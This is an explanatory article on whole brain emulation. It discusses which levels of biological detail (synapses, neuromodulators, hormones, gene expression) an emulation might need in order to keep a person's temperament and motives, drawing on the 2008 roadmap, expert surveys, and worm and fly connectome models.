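# How much biological detail a brain emulation needs to preserve personality and motivation

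## Levels of detail and what counts as keeping a person

Whole brain emulation, which science fiction usually calls "uploading", is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain as a computer model. A laboratory would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software and run it. If the copy were faithful enough, it would behave essentially as the original brain would have. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, and Ed Muir of the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation is probably still a few decades away. Claims about how much biological detail an emulation would need therefore rest on argument, expert judgement and partial models of much smaller animals such as worms and flies.

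A copy might talk, remember and solve problems but have a different temperament from the person whose brain was scanned, or want different things. There is a long-running dispute over how much detail would prevent this, starting with what "emulation" means.

### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop in May 2007, gave the field much of its vocabulary. In its usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results at a chosen level of description. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which reviews progress since then, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can pick up the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary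 never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Likewise, a model of someone's stated preferences can repeat them, but it lacks whatever would have produced that person's next preference.

Usage of the term "brain simulator" is not entirely settled. Max Schons, who led the 2025 review, told the Allen Institute that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, but wrote in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Language models do not emulate a brain under either usage.

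Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter definition. The brain's state at time t is x(t). A rule f determines the next state from the current state and the inputs I, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a small tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states, so that the match cannot come from a cleverly chosen G. No model can match a chaotic system this closely for long, because tiny initial differences grow, and the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics. They therefore allow a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise and its behaviour stays within the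 range expected of the original.

Much then depends on which variables x includes. If a woman's stress hormones are part of the state that drives her behaviour and the model has no variable for them, F cannot equal f, even if the model copies her brain's wiring exactly.

### The biological ingredients

A brain emulation might need to include several kinds of biological detail. Neurons carry the brain's fast signals, and a human brain has about 86 billion of them. A neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, when its inputs push the voltage across its membrane high enough, and protein pores in the membrane called ion channels shape the pulse. Synapses are the junctions where one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter, and lasting changes in their strength underlie long-term memory. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are signalling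 chemicals that change how neurons respond instead of simply exciting or inhibiting them. Hormones are chemical messengers that mostly travel in the blood, so many of those that act on the brain come from glands elsewhere in the body. Glia are non-neuronal brain cells that feed and insulate neurons and perhaps also signal to them. Gene expression refers to which genes a cell is using and how strongly, and it determines which proteins the cell contains, including ion channels and receptors for these chemicals.

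### What counts as success

Whether a model needs all of this depends on what it has to achieve. Sandberg and Bostrom arrange nine success criteria in a hierarchy. The lowest four are milestones: a parts list, a complete scan, a database that combines the two, and a model that shows basic brain-like activity such as slow-wave sleep. The upper five describe something closer to a person.

| Criterion | Name | What the emulation must do |
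|---|---|---|
| 4 | Species generic | Show the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity |
| 5 | Individual | Resemble the activity of one particular brain more than that of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit | Fill a particular social role and win acceptance in it |
| 6b | Mind | Have conscious experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
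| 6c | Personal identity | Count as a continuation of the original mind |

Personality and motivation fall mainly under criterion 5. They also matter for 6a, but only at its demanding end. Filling an ordinary role is weak evidence that an emulation has preserved someone's character, since many people could do an accountant's job without being like the accountant who left. In the limiting case, however, people who know the person could not tell the emulation's answers from the original's, which is a kind of personalised Turing test. Criterion 6b concerns experience. Criterion 6c concerns whether the emulation is the same person who went into the scanner, a philosophical question that can stay open even if the psychological copy is perfect.

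Criterion 5 is weaker than it first looks because it only requires the copy to be nearer to the original than to anybody else. If a cautious, affectionate man's emulation is noticeably less cautious but keeps his memories, skills and way of talking, it still passes, because it is far more like him than like his neighbour. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the emulation should give correct internal and behavioural responses, and that people should be able to recognise a familiar animal in its emulation. But they name memories and skills as the things to retain, without mentioning temperament or wants, and they don't say how large a change in temperament or wants would count as failure.

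Sandberg and Bostrom do not examine criteria 6a, 6b and 6c because they consider them poorly understood and hard to turn into a test. They also think it is unclear how far meeting criteria 4 and 5 would entail meeting these. The workshop also avoided questions of identity and ethics. So the document that supplies most of the field's estimates of required detail does not address how much detail would preserve a person's character.

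### Traits, drives and values

To ask whether an emulation preserves a person's character, we need to distinguish traits, drives and values. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as being quick to anger or slow to trust. A drive is a bodily or emotional push to act, like hunger, fear or a craving. A value is something a person endorses as worth pursuing, and people often hold to their values against their drives. For example, a man who has given up drinking may want a drink every evening. The wanting is a drive, his sobriety is a value, and his stubbornness in sticking to it is a trait.

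A faulty copy could lose any one of these and keep the others. If the chemistry behind his craving were missing, the emulated man would still say that he values being sober, and his friends might notice nothing, but he would have lost the struggle that organised his days. If the craving survived without the memories that made him stop, he would be much worse off, and the fault would be much easier to see.

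Such partial failures can be expected because the three may depend on different biology. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute about the body's role. One side holds that the brain's state responds constantly to hormones, metabolites and other body chemistry, so capturing someone's baseline temperament and drives could require simulating that internal environment closely. The other holds that enduring identity lies in long-term memories and personality traits, which the brain's own structure and dynamics presumably encode, while moods and hormonal influences come and go. Its supporters point out that people lose limbs, organs, and even cochleas or retinas without losing who they are.

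Together, the two positions suggest that drives depend more on body chemistry and traits more on brain structure. This division is hard to apply because it puts "temperament" with chemistry and "personality traits" with structure, though the terms overlap a great deal. A person may worry all her life because of her circuits, the density of some receptor, or her usual level of some hormone, and a structural copy would preserve the circuits far more reliably than the hormone level. The argument from lost body parts does not settle the question either, because losing a leg leaves the glands in place, and a patient who loses a gland usually takes its hormone as a drug.

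It is unclear under either position which parts of the brain hold a person's values. They presumably depend on long-term memory and learned concepts, which would mean they are stored largely in the synapses. But people's values also shift over the years with what feels good and what hurts, so a copy with altered drives could start with the original person's values and later lose them.

The success criteria divide along similar lines. Hunger and fear are species-typical, so a generic emulation that met criterion 4 would have them. How strongly a particular person feels them, and what triggers them, falls under criterion 5.

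### The eleven levels

To compare degrees of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at the workshop. Higher numbers mean finer detail, and each level from 4 to 10 broadly keeps what the lower-numbered levels contain and adds something.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks | Ingredient that enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | |
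| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional modules, with connections common to the species | |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections | |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses | Synaptic states |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and modulation states | Neuromodulation, as an effect on the neuron |
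| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment | Signalling chemicals, as quantities |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression | Gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger units | |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit, and the cell's internal geometry | |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules | |
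| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters for anything to do with mood or motivation. A level 5 model can represent that a neuron has become more excitable because dopamine has acted on it. A level 6 model tracks the amount of dopamine in each compartment, a small stretch of a neuron treated as a single unit, so the change in excitability can arise from the model's own chemistry.

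Hormones and glia have no level of their own on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. They treat both chiefly in a list of complications beyond ordinary synaptic transmission that an emulation may or may not need to include, and mention hormones briefly when discussing chemistry inside neurons and simulation of the body. The scale is therefore a poor guide to some of the ingredients most relevant to drives. A level 6 model could track dozens of chemicals in every compartment and still lack a body to send it hunger signals, while a level 4 or 5 model with a crude hormone supply might reproduce hunger better. Sandberg and Bostrom allow different levels in different parts of one model, so designing an emulation involves choosing both how fine the detail is and how much of the brain and body to cover.

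A coarse model of a brain region needs little data, but researchers must know what the region computes before they can write the model. Finer models require less of this understanding because their rules are closer to basic physics and chemistry, but they need enormous quantities of simple data and more computing power. Emulation therefore appeals to people who do not expect neuroscience to explain the mind soon.

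### Whether the detail can stop anywhere

Emulation at any level above the lowest assumes scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking smaller-scale details. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast lasers with fluid turbulence. In a laser, atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field to produce a few large-scale patterns of light, called modes. Physicists can calculate how the modes grow and decay without tracking individual atoms. Turbulence lacks scale separation because swirls of many sizes affect one another, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small scale as well. Computers have scale separation, since their logic operations are separate enough from the underlying electric currents for one machine to emulate another bit by bit.

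If the brain were like turbulence at every workable scale, whole brain emulation would fail. An emulation's update rule must by definition match the brain's, and a model at any of those scales would leave out causes from smaller scales. Biologists might still learn something about that scale from the model, but it would not be a copy of the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several possible cut-offs. One is at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength might replace the detailed chemistry. Another is between individual molecules and their concentrations. They think a higher cut-off, at small columns of cortical neurons, is less likely. They regard the atomic scale as a likely cut-off but a last resort, because it would take far more computation. They also cite experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. These results count against models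 that only average over groups of neurons, at least for some decisions, but they don't settle whether a model needs variables for anything inside the neuron.

A cut-off might also exist for one purpose and not for another. As Sandberg and Bostrom state the assumption, enough detail at some level suffices for "one or more of the higher criteria", but the same level may not suffice for all of them. Chemistry that makes little difference to whether a model walks, talks and learns like a human being could make a large difference to whether it is as irritable as the original. They propose modelling the same piece of brain at several resolutions to see where the results begin to differ, ideally against a reference model at the highest possible resolution. To test personality this way, researchers would first have to choose measures of temperament and motivation, because matching firing patterns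 over a few seconds doesn't show whether a coarse model would reproduce a mood that lasts a month.

### What the 2007 workshop thought necessary

With no such comparison available, the organisers informally polled the 2007 workshop, where participants appeared to agree that emulation would need level 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that some elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at least at first, but that a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics. Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that the first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out.

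Fiala separated two questions that the poll had combined. He thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, chemical signalling inside cells, protein changes and random synaptic release contribute to the brain's computation. Other participants put the minimum for individual properties at level 5. Neuromodulation is included from level 5 onward, so this is close to a disagreement about whether preserving the wiring and synapses alone would preserve the person.

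The poll is weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including Robin Hanson, an economist, and Toby Ord, a philosopher, as well as neuroscientists and engineers. People who attend a workshop on brain emulation are also more likely than most people to think it feasible. The question was what emulation would take, and individual character was only a side issue. The result is best read as the working assumption of an interested group in 2007, and the roadmap based its plans on it.

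Sandberg and Bostrom rated how likely each complication was to be necessary and how hard it would be to include.

| Feature | Likelihood that emulation needs it | Expected difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic adaptation (brief changes in strength with use) | Very likely | Minor |
| Neurotransmitters and neuromodulators still unknown in 2008 | Very likely | Minor |
| Ion channels still unknown in 2008 | Very likely | Minor |
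| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
| Volume transmission (signals that diffuse through the fluid between cells) | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Body chemical environment, including hormones | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and remodelling of connections | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glia | Possible | Minor |
| Ephaptic effects (neighbouring neurons affecting each other electrically) | Possible | Medium |
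| Ongoing activity at the moment of scanning | Very unlikely | Profound |

Sandberg and Bostrom also rated quantum computation, analog computation and true randomness very unlikely to be needed. All of these ratings are informal judgements, and the labels oversimplify some of them. Unknown neuromodulators are labelled "minor" because they should resemble the known ones, of which there were already more than 200. Yet in the text Sandberg and Bostrom say that modelling all modulatory interactions is probably crucial, given their effects on mood, learning and perception, and they call building quantitative models of those interactions "a sizeable challenge". For preserving motivation, the text seems a better guide than the label.

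Some ratings also depend on how long the emulation has to last. The growth of new neurons takes more than a week to matter, and the two authors thought a modeller could ignore it in an emulation meant to be faithful for a few days. Someone who wanted to go on being themselves for decades would be less willing to leave it out. Gene expression is not on the list because it has its own level, but they were also unsure whether a model could reproduce every form of lasting change in neurons without simulating the gene network behind it.

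The judgment that an emulation is very unlikely to need the brain's ongoing activity has the best evidence, which comes from medicine. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that people have recovered function and personal identity after comas, and after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity. Character must therefore survive in something more durable than the current pattern of firing. These recoveries cannot show how fine that durable structure is, because every molecule of the brain was still there when the patient woke.

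### The price of each level

A more detailed emulation needs more computing power. The 2008 estimates measure this in FLOPS, the number of basic arithmetic operations per second, and assume a human brain emulated in real time.

| Level | What the machine must update | Processing (FLOPS) | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ compartments with 10 variables each | 10²² | 10,000 |
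| 6 | 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 metabolites each | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7 | 10¹⁶ compartments with 1,000 proteins and metabolites each | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |

Sandberg and Bostrom calculate these totals by multiplying the number of items by the operations per item and the time steps per second. At level 6, for instance, 10¹⁸ quantities × 1,000 operations × 10,000 time steps per second gives 10²⁵ operations per second. They describe the inputs as order-of-magnitude guesses and "quite debatable". The factors they give for level 4 (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations, 1,000 steps) multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the total they print.

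Moving from spikes to electrophysiology multiplies the estimated processing power by 10,000, and adding metabolites multiplies it by another 1,000. Adding proteins and gene expression after that multiplies it by only ten. If a faithful copy of someone's moods needed transmitter concentrations anyway, processing power would be a poor reason to leave out gene expression, though measuring protein and gene expression levels in a dead brain is a separate problem. At levels more detailed than 7, the estimate rises to 10³⁰ FLOPS at level 9 and 10⁴³ for individual molecules, so a brain that had to be simulated molecule by molecule would in practice be impossible to emulate.

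Hardware has since reached the least demanding row. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the supercomputer El Capitan, which exceeds 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, and put the typical cost of such machines at about $600 million. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and one to three million gigabytes of memory, and he expects moving data between chips to be a tighter limit than arithmetic. He also describes a 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of natural speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, so the model preserves almost nothing of the individual.

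### The question since 2025

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of necessary biological detail a "central, unresolved question". They consider the functional importance of glia, neuromodulators and specific proteins poorly understood, and they report that experts still disagree on whether modelling neurons is detailed enough or whether a model must include individual molecules. Their hardware estimate is "radically uncertain" for the same reason, and the 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS remains open. They regard the question as strictly empirical, and they plan to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies to find out which factors a model can omit before anyone funds a mammalian emulation.

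They do set a minimum, in a table that runs from pure simulation to full emulation. The row labelled "minimal brain emulation" lists an accurate connectome (a complete map of which neurons connect to which), neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulator systems, approximately a whole body, and possibly non-neuronal cells. The neuron detail is roughly level 5 of the 2008 ladder, but the coverage goes considerably further than the poll did, since neuromodulation and the body are now required. As they stress, meeting this minimum does not show that an emulation is accurate, and they expressly leave out whether it would preserve personality.

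Schons notes that no official list exists but gives a similar one: the wiring, some non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, the neural activity that follows from these, and changes in wiring with experience. No existing model has all of them. He expects the first human emulations to be generic and not to preserve anyone's personality, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many people to get enough. Such emulations would meet the 2008 criterion 4 but not criterion 5.

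People who work on biostasis, the preservation of a body or brain in the hope of later revival, have to decide now what to save. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) describes many disagreements among them about how detailed a scan must be to preserve personal identity. Some criticise one scanning proposal because it would capture no molecular information. Since these disagreements cannot be settled yet, most favour keeping as much of the brain's molecular structure as possible.

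## What the wiring diagram fixes and what has to be inferred

Most people who think brain emulation could work expect the connectome to contain most of what makes a person distinct. They reason that people have much the same kinds of neuron, ion channel and neurotransmitter, and differ mainly in how genes and experience have connected these parts. If so, a laboratory could measure the connections in one person's brain, take the properties of the parts from studies of other people, and recreate something close to that person.

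The evidence for this is mostly evidence about memory, and it has to be stretched to cover temperament and motivation.

### Memory and the connections

In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the blood flow for part of an operation, and the brain can become electrically silent. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites evidence that long-term memories survive this. It also cites an experiment in which blocking the production of new proteins disrupted a memory when done around the time of learning, but had no effect when done six or more days later. Established memories therefore seem to need neither continuous electrical activity nor continuous protein production, so whatever holds them must be fairly static.

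That leaves many candidates. Synapses are fairly static, but so are the mix of ion channels in a neuron's membrane, the chemical marks on its DNA and the insulation around its fibres. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list all of these as possible stores. They also describe how dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron where many synapses sit, disappear from mature neurons of the hippocampus (a region important for memory) when the tissue is cold and reappear in the same places when it warms up. If people keep their memories through cooling of this kind, something other than the visible spine must preserve its location.

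Expert opinion leans towards synapses as the main site of memory storage. Mu-ming Poo and colleagues (2016), in *What is memory?*, claimed a clear consensus that specific assemblies of synapses store memories. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, were more careful, writing that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing. In 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 from a list of researchers on the physical trace of memory and 279 who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Among all respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details.

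Their other answers were much less confident. Only 45.6% agreed that a scientist could in principle read even one specific memory from a static brain map detailed enough to show individual biomolecules, and 32.1% disagreed. A majority thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some cases. The median estimate of the chance that a well-preserved brain would hold enough information to decode some memories was 41%, but estimates clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an answer near the median.

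*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* put the same statement about connectivity to 22 people in the field, and 17 of the 21 who chose a standard answer (81%) agreed. The paper notes that such people are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists. The surveys share two authors, both from biostasis organisations, and fewer than one in eight of the neuroscientists sent the larger survey answered it. I think the surveys show that synaptic storage is the majority view, but that people hold it with a good deal of doubt.

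 Neither result bears directly on personality.

A man with severe amnesia can still be recognisably kind or short-tempered. Some traits probably do work like memories. A woman who is slow to trust because people have let her down has learned to be that way, and whatever stores the lesson stores part of the trait. Her general level of energy or anxiety is less obviously learned. There is little direct evidence that synapses hold temperament. Studies comparing the size or thickness of brain regions on MRI scans with scores on personality questionnaires have mostly found weak links, even in large samples. This doesn't refute the connectome view, because each point in an ordinary MRI scan averages over many thousands of neurons and shows no synapses. But the case for synapses holding temperament still rests largely on the analogy with memory.

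### The worm

Small animals allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare predictions from the wiring with the neurons' actual activity. The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet the median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey did not expect even odds of an emulated worm until about 2045.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, then switched on one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, and watched the others. Across 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They were confident that 1,310 of these pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that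 activity in one neuron reliably changed activity in the other, by whatever route.

To see what the anatomy would predict, they built a model from the connectome. It took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene expression, and used common assumptions about timing. They then stimulated the model's neurons in the same way and compared the responses. The model's R² was below 0, which is worse than guessing the average response every time (a perfect match would score 1).

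Pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to be functionally connected, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But many directly wired pairs showed no functional connection, and some neurons with almost no wired route between them responded strongly to each other.

To test whether wrong connection strengths and signs could explain the mismatch between the wiring diagram and the measurements, Randi and colleagues let both vary to fit the measurements, but allowed no connection absent from the diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor. Mutant worms with a defect in signalling outside synapses matched the anatomy somewhat better than normal worms did, though still poorly, so chemical signals that bypass the wiring explain part of the mismatch.

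This result may not apply directly to people. The engineered worms were unhealthy, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second against a normal 0.15, and they were immobilised during the recordings. The model's assumptions about timing could also be wrong. Signals that spread by diffusion may suit a tiny animal better than a large brain. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has worked on emulation since the 1990s, said in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser that the worm is a poor stand-in for mammals and that he preferred the fruit fly. The worm's neurons don't spike, he said, and each does a sophisticated job of its own, which makes them more like 302 brain regions than 302 neurons.

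Recent worm models still omit signalling outside synapses. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) compares groups of neurons that synchronise in a wiring-based simulation with groups in the measured atlas. The groupings differ, though the comparison is loose because the sets of neurons don't match. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) focuses on a core set of neurons involved in movement and compares its simulated stimulation with the atlas data.

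### The fly

The fly results are more encouraging for the connectome. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled more than 127,000 neurons of the adult fruit fly's brain with very simple parts. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting value. When a neuron fires, it shifts the voltage of each neuron it connects to by

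ΔV = ± (number of synapses) × W,

where the sign depends on the sending neuron's predicted transmitter. A neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold fires and resets. W, the effect of a single synapse, is the only free parameter. The other values came from earlier experiments and models, and every neuron shares them.

Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made the relevant motor neuron fire in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100, so the result depends on the real wiring. They then compared the model's predictions about particular neuron types with experiments on living flies.

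| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types known to respond to sugar will respond | 10 of 10 |
| The same ten can trigger extension | 8 of 10 |
| Five cell types known to be required for extension are required | 3 of 5 |
| In a screen of 106 cell types, these will trigger extension | 10 of 11 |
| In the same screen, these will not | 91 of 95 |

Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy in the screen at over 90%. A model that always predicted "no" would have scored about 87%, because only 14 of the 106 cell types triggered extension in real flies. It is more impressive that 10 of the 11 cell types the model predicted would trigger extension did so, since cell types picked at random would have done so about one time in eight. The model missed the other 4 of the 14.

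One cell type, Usnea, matters a great deal in real flies but not in the model. When the team disrupted a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that it works partly through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Another cell type, Phantom, probably triggers feeding by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

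The model's lack of resting activity may matter more for motivation than for reflexes. Much of what we call a disposition looks like a bias that exists before any stimulus arrives, and a brain with no resting activity has no obvious place to keep one. The model also has no variable for hunger, so it responds to sugar the same way every time, whereas a real fly's response depends on whether it has eaten.

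Mapping a brain at this resolution destroys it, so nobody could compare the model with the fly whose wiring it used, and all the behavioural tests ran on other flies. The model's success is therefore evidence that wiring captures something flies have in common, which is progress towards the species-generic criterion 4. It is not evidence about criterion 5, although Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, notes that flies have idiosyncratic "personalities".

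Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) report in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* that networks built on measured wiring can predict activity in the fly's visual neurons. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used wiring to predict that six cell types help the fly see shapes, and offered this as a hypothesis to test. Vision suits this approach because researchers know roughly what a visual circuit is for and can tell when a model gets it wrong. Nobody has a comparable description of what a circuit for caution should compute.

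Only some virtual animals are controlled by a model of their nervous system. Schons describes two worm models, OpenWorm and the newer BAAIWorm, that combine neural wiring with a simulated body, and he calls their behaviour limited and often inaccurate. NeuroMechFly, a detailed virtual fly, walks, grooms and flies, but as of October 2025 a mix of biologically inspired control methods produced its movements, and its developers had not yet connected it to a model of the fly's neurons. Its walking is therefore not evidence that a fly's connectome can make a body walk.

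### Filling in the missing numbers

Schons estimates that a digital neuron with its synapses usually needs thousands of parameters. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so emulating one would take roughly 10¹⁴ parameters. A wiring diagram supplies only some of these, so modellers have to get the rest in other ways.

Modelers usually start with cell type. Software or a human expert sorts each neuron by its shape, its connections and, where the scan shows them, its molecular markers. The model then gives every neuron of that type the same electrical properties, measured in similar cells from other animals. Cell type also helps predict whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory, though not always reliably, since many mammalian neurons release both kinds of transmitter.

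The strength of each synapse has to be inferred, because an electron microscope shows how many synapses join two neurons and how big they are, but not how strongly each one acts. Shiu and colleagues multiplied the number of synapses by a constant. A more refined approach would use a library of synapses that researchers had both imaged and recorded from, and give each synapse in the model the typical strength for its appearance. Koene describes this as sampling from probability distributions. Its weakness is that a value plausible for that kind of synapse may be wrong for the particular synapse being modeled.

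If recordings from the animal exist, modellers can use them to fit the remaining parameters. They repeatedly run the model, compare its activity with the recordings, and adjust the parameters to reduce the difference. Then they test the model on recordings they held back. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many parameters are unconstrained without recordings, and that even passive recordings often don't determine a single set of values.

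Different parameter sets can produce the same behaviour. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. Suppose a neuron's output is its excitability g times the strength w of its input connection times the input x. A model with g = 2 and w = 1 and a model with g = 1 and w = 2 both turn an input of 3 into an output of 6, so nobody could tell them apart from recordings of inputs and outputs alone. If learning then adds 1 to w in both models, the first model's output rises to 12 and the second's only to 9. Two copies that differed in this way would match the original on the day of the scan but respond differently to the same experience afterwards.

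Unrecorded neurons cause a separate problem. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, or an unrecorded neuron C may be driving both. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) presents a method meant to give consistent estimates of causal effects despite unrecorded neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues likewise argue for stimulating neurons as well as recording them. This approach is feasible in a worm but a long way off in people. By Schons's figures, single-cell recordings have reached about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50% in a worm, 2% in a mouse and roughly none in a human.

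### An average person with someone's memories

This is why Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic: most of their unmeasured parameters would have to come from other people. We can write the true value of some property in one neuron, say its excitability, as

θ = μ + δ + ε,

where μ is the average for that cell type across the population, δ is how far this person's cells of that type differ from the average, and ε is the quirk of the individual neuron. Using population averages keeps μ and throws away δ and ε.

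Losing ε may not matter much if the quirks of many neurons cancel out. Losing δ may matter more, because δ shifts every cell of a type in the same direction. For example, a man might have been a worrier since childhood, with threat-detecting neurons that are all slightly more excitable than most people's. An emulation with his connectome and average excitability would know his friends, his trade and the things he used to worry about, but it might be noticeably calmer than he was. It would not seem faulty, since average excitability is normal for a human being, and it could easily meet criterion 4.

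Whether it would also meet criterion 5 depends on how much of him is in the wiring. If his worrying had also shaped his synapses over forty years, the connectome would preserve some of it. Criterion 5 is a fairly low bar, so his memories might be enough to meet it. If researchers had to guess the wiring too, as they partly do in current rodent models, the result would clearly be a failure, because the brain would work but resemble nobody in particular.

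Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists to estimate the chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour, given a complete structural map of its brain and recordings from other members of its species. The median answer was 40%. With recordings from the animal itself, it rose to 62%. These are guesses about memory by people who had never seen such an emulation, but they suggest that neuroscientists expect an individual's own activity to contain information that the structure and the species average don't.

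### Koene's objection

Koene thinks the 2008 roadmap concentrated on the wrong problem. He told Muehlhauser that it dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does by observing its inputs and outputs. The researcher chooses a piece of brain, decides which signals matter, and finds a function that turns the inputs into the outputs, without needing to know everything inside that piece.

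His main example is Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, which used a mathematical tool called a Volterra expansion. It writes a system's output y at time t as a sum of terms of increasing complexity:

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) x(t−a) + Σ Σ k₂(a,b) x(t−a) x(t−b) + …

The first sum adds the effects of individual past inputs, and the double sum adds the effects of pairs of inputs, so two spikes close together can have more than twice the effect of one. Researchers estimate the weights k from recordings. Koene wants to break the brain into many small boxes, identify each one, and use the connectome to join them. He expects spike timing to be enough detail for much of the brain, with more needed in some places, and thinks it less likely that every protein will need to be mapped.

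This would deal with the missing δ, because the measurements would come from the person's own brain. But a box's accuracy depends on the conditions under which researchers observed it. If they recorded a man's neurons while he was rested, fed and fairly content, the fitted function might be wrong for the same neurons when he was starving or bereaved, which is when character tends to show. Muehlhauser had also asked Koene to define success as criterion 6a, filling a social role, so Koene estimated the detail needed for that, not for preserving a temperament.

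### Copying without understanding

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a complete database of the brain's parts and their local rules would produce the right behaviour even if nobody could explain it. They concede that some functional understanding is necessary, if only to recognise which data are relevant.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, thinks this concession covers most of the work (*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, 2023). He agrees that the first step is to map a human connectome, with as much additional data as possible, but doubts that anybody could then emulate a person by characterising neurons one type at a time.

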